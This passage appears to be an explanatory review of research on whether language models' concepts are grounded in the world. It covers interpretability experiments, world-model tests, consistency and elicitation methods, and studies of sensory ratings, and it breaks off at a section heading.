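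In one test, the notes described a child asking for a new book, and the speech began "I love this". The network should then give the spoken token "book" a higher probability than if the notes had mentioned a toy. Wu and colleagues measured this with surprisal, *s* = −log P, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability. For each of 100 nouns, they calculated

gain = average *s*(word | mismatched scene) − *s*(word | matching scene).

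If a matching scene raised the probability of "book" from 0.005 to 0.02, the gain would be ln 4, or about 1.4. The gain grew during training. At first it was larger for words whose two tokens often appeared near each other, but this relationship weakened as the gain kept growing. Wu and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence can't fully explain the link. Their conclusion is reasonable, but they only counted whether both tokens appeared in the same 512-token stretch, and a finer count might explain more.

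They then looked for the mechanism in a 12-layer network and found that the scene influenced the word most strongly in layers 7 to 9. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the vector for the current one. "Gather" heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, collect information from the surrounding tokens into the scene's "book". "Aggregate" heads, in layers 7 to 9, carry information from the scene's "book" to the position where the network predicts the spoken word.

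To test whether the heads mattered, the researchers set the heads' outputs to zero. Late in training, zeroing the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, so the probability of the right word roughly halved. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, and the same was true of zeroing the gather heads.

The effect also appeared in Mamba-2, a newer type of network, but not in one-directional LSTMs. An LSTM reads from left to right and compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size, so it can't go back and look up the scene's "book". The LSTMs learned which words tend to go together but not how to use the scene they were given, so a model can have the first ability without the second.

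### Is an environment made of tokens part of the world?

The notes in these transcripts stand in for a child's surroundings, but a person had already looked at the scene and chosen the words. The network processes the notes as tokens, like the rest of the transcript. If the notes had been in French, the same experiment would have shown a network learning to translate, and nobody would say that linking "livre" to "book" had connected either word to books. As in Harnad's dictionary, symbols are linked only to other symbols. Wu and colleagues accept that the experiment can be viewed as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols become connected to one another.

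They also ran a version with photographs, which is harder to dismiss. An image network that had never learned from text turned each photograph into vectors, which replaced the notes. For the mismatched scenes, a program painted over the object in question. The gain was smaller but still clear. Silencing heads that carried information from the object's part of the photograph again raised surprisal.

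In that version, the scene comes from light reflected by a real book rather than from someone's description of it. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, this is evidence of sensorimotor grounding, but it doesn't settle what makes the image vectors about books. The interventions show that the image vectors causally affect the word. The causal link from the book to those vectors depends on the camera and on how the image network learned.

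### Taxi routes through an impossible Manhattan

A model can use an internal map that is badly wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual test, which checks whether the model's next step is legal, can miss this. One example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, would make a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

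Researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated turn-by-turn directions between them on a map of 4,580 intersections. They then trained three networks to predict the next turn, one on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and one on random wandering. All three did very well on the usual tests. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips.

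Their own test of "compression" used pairs of routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A driver has the same options after either route, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. They also replaced some of the networks' turns with other legal ones to simulate detours.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression (best is 1) | Valid routes when 10% of turns are detours |
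|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest in traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random wandering | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

Finally, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes produced by the network that had learned from random wandering. Their method assumed that the network was following real streets unless its directions made this impossible. The map still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional mistakes by a network with an otherwise correct map would not explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map looked much more like Manhattan.

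The compression test is strict because a pair of routes fails if the network accepts even one of 30 sampled continuations after the first route but rejects it after the second. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that half the streets are wrong. The network with this score still reached its destination 97% of the time when half its turns were random detours. The other two networks failed more clearly. Probes could find their location in more than 90% of cases, but only 69% and 52% of their routes were valid when each turn had just a 1% chance of a detour.

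The same tests gave very different results for two Othello networks trained by Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and the one trained on about 110,000 championship games scored 0.00. Random play covers far more of the game than expert play, and there were also far more random games. The best Othello results may therefore not apply to language models, because human writing, like expert play, tends to have a purpose and follow familiar patterns.

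### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton explained that shape with a force that also makes apples fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's force law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

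To find out what the network had learned, they trained it further on a few examples of a new task and looked at how it generalised. A few examples fit many possible rules, so the rule a network adopts shows which rules it tends towards. One new task was to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to predictions from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

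They also tested three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. Most of the results were poor, although these models could certainly have stated Newton's law. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to guess what the numbers meant, which makes the failure less informative.

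Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit network's failure largely to how its data was encoded, in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. Nothing in the tokens showed which intervals were close together, and the network only partly learned this. It therefore couldn't properly measure the distances it needed to compute the force.

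Liu and colleagues instead gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. It learned to predict orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also let it see only the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newtonian force. The reason is that over a short interval Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

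To predict the next position from only the latest ones, a network needs the acceleration, which depends on the force, but if it has a long history it can continue the curve instead.

So a network trained to predict can learn a force law, but it won't always. Liu and colleagues also set an easier task, since all their planets orbited identical suns, and they chose the short window because they knew that Newton's law needs only recent positions. An ellipse is a real feature of an orbit, so a network that fits ellipses has learned something true about planets, even though it can't apply it to falling objects.

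The 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues raises a similar problem for Othello. They took networks that could already predict moves and trained them to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seemed to have learned just enough of the board for their task. Li and colleagues' edits can't rule this out, because they scored only legal moves. But when networks were trained to tell which colour had more discs, one that had first learned to predict moves reached 96% accuracy, against 75% for one starting from scratch. The answer depends on every disc, so learning to predict moves had taught the network more about the board than which moves were legal.

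### Tiers of understanding and the exploitation condition

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use findings of this kind to distinguish three tiers of machine understanding:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the different ways in which something can appear. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a direction in the activations that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures.
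- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. The Othello board fits here.
- **Principled understanding** replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them. A network that learned Newton's law from orbits would have it.

They add that models often run several mechanisms for one task in parallel, which makes their understanding, if they have any, very unlike a person's. The Othello network's two ways of finding legal moves seem to be an example. The tiers help sort results, but they don't show whether a model's concepts are grounded in the world, because a network could have all three for a made-up world such as Middle-earth.

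Williams's exploitation condition is closer to the question. It requires that later processing respond to an internal structure and that success depend on that structure's match with something outside the model. The Othello network trained on random games meets both parts. Editing a square on its internal board changed its predictions, and the predictions were right for whichever board the activations matched. The network exploits a match with positions in Othello, at least for the discs that affect which moves are legal.

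The Golden Gate Bridge direction clearly meets the first part. When researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in answer to almost anything, including a question about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. But the amplification made its answers worse, and nobody had varied how well an internal structure matched the real bridge. A better test would change where the model represents the bridge and check whether its driving directions go wrong in the way we would expect from that change.

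Wu and colleagues' aggregate heads affect later processing and improve predictions, but they carry single items from a scene to a word. This usefully connects the model with a note or a photograph, but it is not yet a map whose pattern of relations could match the world. Nobody edited the location that probes found in the taxi networks to test whether the networks used it. The two taxi networks trained on shortest routes coped so badly with detours that they were probably not relying on an accurate street map. The first orbit network predicted orbits almost perfectly without having learned a match with Newton's law, so it can't have been exploiting one.

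## Can behaviour tell grounded concept use from self-consistent use?

Outsiders usually can't edit the activations of a commercial model, but anyone can test its behaviour. An obvious test is to have a model use a concept and then, in a separate conversation, check its own work. Suppose a researcher asks for an example of a fish and later asks whether that example is a fish. There are four possible results:

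| | First answer correct | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Second answer agrees** | "Salmon", then "yes" | "Whale", then "yes" |
| **Second answer disagrees** | "Salmon", then "no" | "Whale", then "no" |

A consistency test passes both results in the top row and fails both in the bottom row. If the two answers disagree, one of them must be wrong, so the test can expose a mistake even if the researcher knows nothing about fish. But both answers may be wrong even when they agree. A model that always treats whales as fish will pass every time, and so would a phlogiston chemist questioned about phlogiston.

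### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word did not rhyme. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls failures like this potemkins, after the sham Potemkin villages.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" begins with why exams work for people. An exam covers very few of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Let *f*\* be the correct way of sorting examples of a concept from non-examples, and let F be the set of ways in which people actually sort them. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if any *f* in F that matches *f*\* on S matches it everywhere. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five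 syllables will reveal the mistake when asked to define one. A model might misunderstand haiku in a way that is not in F, and then it could pass the exam and still misapply the concept elsewhere.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% when asked to edit one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would have got 50% wrong. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current models, but the argument about exams does not depend on them.

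The researchers also tested whether the models had a stable misunderstanding or several conflicting ones. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the result was an example. The incoherence score is twice the rate at which the two responses disagreed, so guessing would give a score of 1. Scores ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o and averaged 0.22. The researchers conclude that models hold conflicting notions of the same concept.

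That seems right for GPT-4o, which gave inconsistent answers about a third of the time. It is less convincing for DeepSeek-R1, which was inconsistent only about 2% of the time but misclassified about 24% of the examples that people had written or collected. Many of its mistakes may have been consistent. Or the examples it generated may have been easy, which is a general weakness of testing a model on its own examples.

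Mancoridis and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that defining a concept correctly is too weak a test of understanding, since we might also want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times as well as state it. When they also required some correct classifications, the models did only modestly better on further questions. The second objection is that people might fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, which is weaker evidence than people's scores would have been.

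A related failure is the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on "A is B" often does not learn "B is A". For example, a model that has read only that a certain woman directed a certain film may name the film when asked what she directed, but fail to name her when asked who directed the film. This suggests that the model has mostly learned which words follow which, rather than a fact it can use in either direction. But most people also find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards, even though they know the order of the letters.

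None of these failures shows that a model's words don't refer. Luke refers to Peano even though he is badly wrong about him. And a haiku is itself text, so a model's trouble with haiku can't be due to never having encountered one.

### Ten models check their own work

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, made the self-checking test much broader. They applied it to ten models and 491 concepts, in 3,951 trials:

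1. They took a question from one of five benchmarks and asked the model which concept it relied on, such as myocardial infarction.
2. They asked the model to produce something with a given property. It might be an unusual example of the concept, a right answer with a wrong explanation, or a version of the question to which "none of the above" is the answer.
3. They asked the same model, separately, whether the result had that property, or had it answer the new question.

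There were 12 such tests. In one trial, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line at a football stadium as an example of a concept and listed some of its attributes, such as being clearly marked. It then judged that the line lacked at least one of them.

Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected for chance. If *p* is the observed rate of agreement and *p*₀ the rate expected from guessing, then

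corrected score = (*p* − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀).

On a yes-or-no test, *p*₀ is 0.5, so raw agreement of 0.80 becomes a corrected score of (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. On a question with five options, *p*₀ is 0.2, and the same raw agreement becomes 0.75. The ten models' average corrected score was 0.89 for recognising their own unusual examples, 0.40 for choosing "none of the above", and −0.08 (slightly worse than guessing) for recognising that they had left a gap in an explanation.

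The correction assumes that a guessing model says "yes" half the time. But in all ten of the yes-or-no tests, "yes" is the answer that counts as consistent. Even the test with non-examples asks whether the text is an *invalid* example. A model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score on all ten, and one that said "yes" at random 80% of the time would score 0.60. The low score for incomplete explanations shows that the models were not agreeing with everything, but some may have agreed more readily than others. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not separated this tendency from consistency. Rewording half the questions so that "no" is the consistent answer would largely separate the two.

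### Are more consistent models more often wrong?

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared self-consistency with a record of real mistakes. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) had AI models play doctor to an AI patient. AI judges picked out the models' mistakes, and medical experts checked them. In one case, the model did not ask enough about a patient's fainting and gave no advice on monitoring blood sugar.

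Mancoridis and Hitzig calculated the share of 215 known mistakes that each model repeated for each of 49 medical concepts. They then tested how this share related to the model's self-consistency on the concept, controlling for its accuracy on medical exam questions. More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. The log-odds coefficient was 1.116, so a model whose corrected consistency was 0.2 higher had about 25% higher odds of repeating a given mistake (*e*^(0.2 × 1.116) ≈ 1.25).

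The link holds only when comparing one model with another. When the analysis controls for overall differences among models, the coefficient falls to 0.147, which is indistinguishable from zero. A model that is more consistent about seizures than about triage is no more likely to repeat mistakes about seizures.

The finding is much weaker than 440 pairs of models and concepts would suggest. Gemini 3 Pro had to be left out, so the comparison rests on nine models, which differ in many other ways. The data are observational, as Mancoridis and Hitzig stress. The result also depends heavily on one test, about incomplete explanations. Without it, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same model. Mancoridis and Hitzig compare this test to a common failure in triage, where a model gives roughly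 the right advice but omits a safety warning. But a model does well on the test by noticing that something is missing, and it is hard to see why noticing omissions would lead a model to make more of them.

The choice of mistakes may also affect the result. Proniakin and colleagues first tried each scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, then gave the other models the scenarios that had reproduced a mistake, so the collection probably over-represents those two models' mistakes. A tendency to say "yes" could also produce the link by itself, if models that readily agree score higher on consistency and are more likely to accept a patient's mistaken assumptions.

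The study gives some reason not to choose a model for its consistency in the hope of greater accuracy, but it is too early to conclude that consistency makes models worse.

### Searching for truth by searching for consistency

Some researchers have used consistency more ambitiously, to find which sentences a model's activations represent as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that truth has a structure few other properties share, because a statement and its negation can't both be true.

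Their method, contrast-consistent search, enters each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe turns the two activations into probabilities, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, that each version is true. Nobody tells the probe the right answers. It learns by minimising the average of

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

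Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Its best result came when Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model, UnifiedQA, began to imitate them, and its accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. The model's activations apparently still distinguished right answers from wrong ones even though its output had become less accurate, which no test of behaviour would have revealed.

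But the formula is unchanged if *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ swap places, so it can't determine which of the two groups of sentences is true. The same problem arises with the circuit that computes "and" or "or" depending on how an engineer reads its outputs. Burns and colleagues scored the more accurate of the two labellings. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the true group, presumably because "A and B" can't be more probable than A.

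Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can get a perfect score under this method without detecting truth. The probe can track any yes-or-no property *h* of questions, such as containing an even number of letters. If it sets *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 for questions that have the property, and the reverse for those that don't, both terms of the method's loss are exactly zero, as they would be for a perfect detector of truth.

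A real probe can't learn every such property, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what probes learn in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Probes trained without labels often learned to detect the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Similarly, when the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes often learned to detect her opinion. The researchers conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. On ordinary questions that feature may be the truth, but the methods don't ensure it.

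### When coherence finds the right answers

A later method did much better. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label thousands of statements as true or false with no answers supplied. They searched for the set of labels with the highest score on

α × Σᵢ log P(label *i* | all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the relative weight of the two parts. The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which happens when the labels all follow one idea the model has. The search starts from a few random labels, then repeatedly picks a statement, labels it and usually keeps the change only if the score rises. The researchers then trained the model on the finished labels and tested it on new items:

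| Task | Coherent labels | Contrast-consistent search | Labels supplied by people or an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 90.9% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless | 68.0% | 53.0% | 65.5% |

The first row matters most for the text-only explanation. If coherence led only to what people usually write, we might expect it to lead to the misconceptions. But people also write a lot correcting well-known misconceptions, and these questions had been public since 2021. Wen and colleagues could not check whether the model had seen the questions in training.

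They also designed a task on which their method should fail. They imagined someone who likes only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. The correct labels were perfectly coherent, but the model had no reason to prefer them to labels based on a more usual idea of a good poem.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation, proving that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data. Optimizing for coherence can bring out what a model has learned, but any connection with the facts has to come from pretraining.

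In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for harder cases. They used fact-checked political statements that were also labelled by political leaning, with no correlation between accuracy and leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly all the methods, including contrast-consistent search and a less compute-intensive method related to Wen and colleagues', still sorted them mainly by politics. In another test, the methods assigned about as much confidence to political value judgements as to sums. So a coherent division of sentences into "true" and "false" may be a division into left and right, and nobody would notice without checking the facts independently.

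### Four criteria for a belief

If consistency is not enough, a longer list of requirements might be. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, to count as a belief:

- Accuracy requires the state to mark mostly true sentences as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. In earlier work they re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained for accuracy alone. On one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the sentences included negations such as "Penguins cannot fly".
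- Coherence requires the state to respect logic and probability, to stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and to extend to combinations of sentences. Too many other properties do this as well.
- Uniformity requires that one way of reading the state work across subjects. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth differed even between positive and negative sentences about cities. And a state could be perfectly uniform while tracking something like how formal a sentence is.
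- Use requires the model to rely on the state when producing its output. Researchers can test this with interventions. But a model might rely just as heavily on a state that tracks what its readers want to hear.

Coherence rules out little, as the popularity of claims shows. Suppose every writer is consistent and has an opinion about everything, and let B(*s*) be the share of writers who believe *s*. If 70% believe that coconuts float, then the other 30% believe that they don't, and the two shares add up to 1. If two claims can't both be true, the share who believe that one or the other is true is the sum of the shares who believe each. B therefore obeys the laws of probability, however wrong the writers are.

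A state that tracked popularity might even meet all four conditions. It would be accurate on settled facts, because most writers get those right, and it would work across subjects and be useful for predicting text. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise that an accuracy test has to use settled facts, and that on those facts truth coincides with properties like being accepted by scientists. Together, the four conditions still exclude many candidates that would meet any one of them alone. But they don't test reference. They concern whether a state marks a sentence as true, given what the sentence means, and the permuted interpretation on which "coconut" refers to mangoes would leave every sentence's truth value unchanged.

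*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a small study, illustrates the gap between carrying information and using it. Lee gave 85 statements to Google's Gemma 3 4B, some of them impossible, such as the claim that a figure is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. A probe distinguished coherent statements from the rest with 79% accuracy when both groups were weighted equally. The model itself labelled 58 of the 85 as paradoxes, including eight of the 17 coherent ones. Lee did not test whether the model used the information the probe found.

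### Changing the facts and nothing else

To separate grounded from merely self-consistent use, researchers would need cases in which a model is equally consistent whether it is right or wrong. They could create them by adding a coin toss to the lighthouse test, in which most documents copy the same error. Suppose they take 200 sealed tins, give each an invented name and toss a coin to decide which ones to fill with sand, so that those sink and the empty ones float. They then train a small model on ordinary text together with two kinds of document:

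1. For each tin, 90 documents state that it floats. They all copy a brochure that someone wrote before the coin tosses.
2. Ten reports come from people who saw the tins in water, and none of them uses "float", "sink" or a synonym. Each report describes one tin of each kind, as in "The tavo drifted to the far wall and I had to dive for the keb." The order varies, so that both names occur with the same words equally often.

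Afterwards, the researchers ask the model whether each tin floats. They also run self-consistency tests in which "no" is the consistent answer half the time, and keep only the tins on which the model never contradicted itself. The result is a single number:

*d* = share of empty tins the model says float − share of sand-filled tins it says float.

A model that follows the brochure says that every tin floats, so *d* is 0. One that works out the facts from the reports has a *d* of 1. Both are perfectly self-consistent, so a consistency test could not distinguish them.

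If *d* were well above 0, the sand would have to be the cause, because only the coin decided which tins received it. Neither the most common statement about the tins nor simple word counts could explain the difference. A *d* of 0 would be harder to interpret, because a small model might be unable to draw the inference at all. Training a second copy without the brochure would help. If that copy answered correctly, the first could presumably have used the reports but followed the most common statement instead.

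A *d* of 1 would be good evidence that the model's answers carry information about the tins, which is one of Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions for grounding. This would be true even if, as a sceptic could say, the model had only learned a subtler pattern in the reports. That pattern would exist because some tins had sand in them, and the model's answers would have been different if the coins had fallen differently.

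## Do perception, action and checked results ground a model's concepts?

In the tin experiment, the model learns about the tins only from what people wrote. Developers could also show it photographs of the tins, give it a robot arm to drop them in water, or reward it whenever a machine confirms one of its answers. Each of these could help by connecting a concept to something it was not about before, or it might just make the model better at applying the concept to what it was already about.

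### Harnad's case for starting with the senses

Harnad held in 1990 that elementary words have to connect with perception. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* breaks his proposal into steps, which work like this for a coconut:

1. Light from the coconut produces a pattern on the retina, and the learner forms an "iconic" copy of it. Such copies let the learner tell things apart.
2. The learner reduces the copies to the features that distinguish coconuts from other things. This "categorical" representation lets the learner identify a coconut.
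3. The word "coconut" names that category.

Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, applies the argument to OpenAI's GPT-4 in a dialogue with it. In his terms, direct grounding comes from learning by trial and error what to do with a kind of thing, such as whether to eat it. Indirect grounding comes from a description in words that the learner has already grounded. Harnad concludes that a text-trained model has neither kind. It can still ground a new word for its readers, as a dictionary can, because they have already grounded the words that explain it.

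Harnad and his co-workers also estimated how many words a learner would have to ground without definitions. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. If the dictionary defines "husk" by "shell" and "shell" by "husk", the arrows form a loop, and the learner must learn one of the two words in some other way. Grounding about 1,000 words is enough to break every loop, and the learner can then learn the rest from definitions.

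The loops are a good reason to doubt that anyone could learn to recognise a coconut from definitions alone. But reference may not require recognition. Luke couldn't pick Peano out of a crowd, but he still refers to him. So Harnad's argument seems to show that perception would let a model identify the coconut among the things in front of it, but it doesn't show that the model's word "coconut" referred to nothing before.

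### Chalmers on thinking without senses

Critics of language models often argue that models cannot think because thought requires senses and models have none. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the premise that thought requires senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and has no mental images, but judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes.

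Chalmers holds that if we can conceive of something, it is possible unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers several reasons why thought without sensing might be impossible. One is that every concept might consist partly of sensory representations, which he finds much less plausible for "two" than for "red". Another is that all thought might depend partly on the thinker's surroundings, which is more plausible for "water" than for "plus". He admits that these arguments are quick and that someone might yet discover a hidden connection between thinking and sensing.

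Chalmers says that the pure thinker arguably could not have the concept of Barack Obama or of water, because it has no connection with either. It could only describe them, for example as whatever has certain abstract features. He then gives it a channel for text and nothing else. After reading that Obama was president and came from Hawaii, this "pure thinker/talker" could think about Obama, much as people come to think about strangers in the news. Unlike Harnad, Chalmers thinks words can supply the first connection with the world, because Obama is among the causes of what people write about him.

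He doesn't argue that language models actually think, and he accepts that senses would add something. A thinker without them would grasp "red" only partially, like Mary, the scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows all the physics of colour but has never seen any. Mary's word still refers to red. A thinker without perception also couldn't think *that coconut* about a coconut in front of it, unless it borrowed the thought from a speaker who mentioned one. Here perception clearly changes what a thought can be about. Text can connect a model with coconuts in general, but the model needs a camera or somebody's remark to connect it with a particular one.

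### Rating the smell of a flower

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested what models learn about sensory and bodily experience. They had four models rate words that people had already rated on numerical scales in two surveys, one of 829 people and the other of 3,500. The surveys had 4,442 words in common. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were also trained on images.

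Seven of the 18 scales measured properties not directly tied to the senses or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. Six covered sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body. Five covered actions of the hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth and throat, torso, and the rest of the head. For "flower", one question was how much people experience it by smelling, and another was how much through actions of the torso. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing.

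On most of the seven non-sensorimotor scales, the models' rankings of the words correlated with people's average rankings at above 0.5. GPT-4 reached 0.93 for pleasantness, compared with 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hands and arms. Xu and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as those people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

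| Scales | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Sensory (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Motor (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Single scales can miss how a concept fits together. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score high for smell, but people consider pasta more like noodles. So Xu and colleagues treated each word's ratings as a point and measured the distances between words,

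*d*(*i*, *j*) = √[Σₖ (*r*ᵢₖ − *r*ⱼₖ)²],

where *r*ᵢₖ is word *i*'s rating on scale *k*. They then correlated each model's distances with each person's. For the two OpenAI models, the average correlation was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but it was 0.21 lower on the motor scales. Google's models did about equally badly on the sensory and motor scales. Taking account of how concrete the words were made little difference.

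Xu and colleagues suggest that movement is hardest for models because people seldom describe it, or because learning about it takes a body. Either way, the results seem to be about accuracy rather than reference. Just as people born blind can refer to red, a model could misjudge how much people smell flowers and still refer to flowers. A model could also match people's ratings just by learning from what they write about their experience. And because models are asked directly for sensory information in a rating task, the results can't show whether they use it when they write about flowers without being asked for it.

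### Did the pictures help?

To find out what images had added, Xu and colleagues first measured how closely people's ratings on each scale followed their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a word is to imagine and 0.01 for taste. They then compared GPT-4's match with people to GPT-3.5's, using a transformation that spreads out correlations close to 1:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)].

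For example, *r* rose from 0.71 to 0.93, so *z* rose from about 0.89 to 1.66. GPT-4's gains tended to be larger on scales more closely related to sight, and this relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in its gains, compared with 26% for Gemini's gains over PaLM.

This is what we would expect if the images helped, but GPT-4 was also a better model in many other ways. Two of the study's results suggest that images are not the whole explanation. When Xu and colleagues compared the models with individual people, GPT-4's biggest improvement over GPT-3.5 was on taste, where the gap from human agreement fell from 2.79 standard deviations to 0.05. Pictures would not obviously teach a model about taste. DeepSeek-V3, a later model that learned from text alone, also did about as well as GPT-4 in the study.

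Chalmers reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without vision on standardised exams, and the scores were usually the same or very similar. He expects images to add little to performance on written tasks if a text-trained model receives the same information in words. An image file is a series of numbers that someone could type out as text, and he finds it puzzling that this change of format should affect which concepts a model has. He is tentatively inclined to say that a text-trained model processing the typed-out image would in a way be sensing.

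Whether a model's concepts refer to things in the world doesn't seem to depend on the format of its input. The pixel values in a photograph of a coconut depend on the light the coconut reflected, even after somebody types them out as text. A written description depends on what the writer noticed and chose to mention. So photographs can give a model information about coconuts that no writer passed on, whether or not the photographs improve its exam results.

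### Counting the mugs

Models that process images still make mistakes that most people would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every closely related version of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual perception than on text.

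The 73% depends partly on Kelly and colleagues' choice to build the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026) instead sets out to establish, without relying on model results, that people can answer its 2,876 visual questions. Models also did poorly on these questions, but the paper cautions that such failures show gaps in ability but don't establish what causes them.

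These miscounts, like other factual errors, are weak evidence against grounding. The small benefit from extra reasoning is more interesting, because reasoning can make a model's statements more consistent with each other but can't reliably recover details lost in image processing, such as the steam above one mug. A model could therefore give a perfectly coherent description of the picture that includes the wrong count.

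### Why a camera or a body may add nothing

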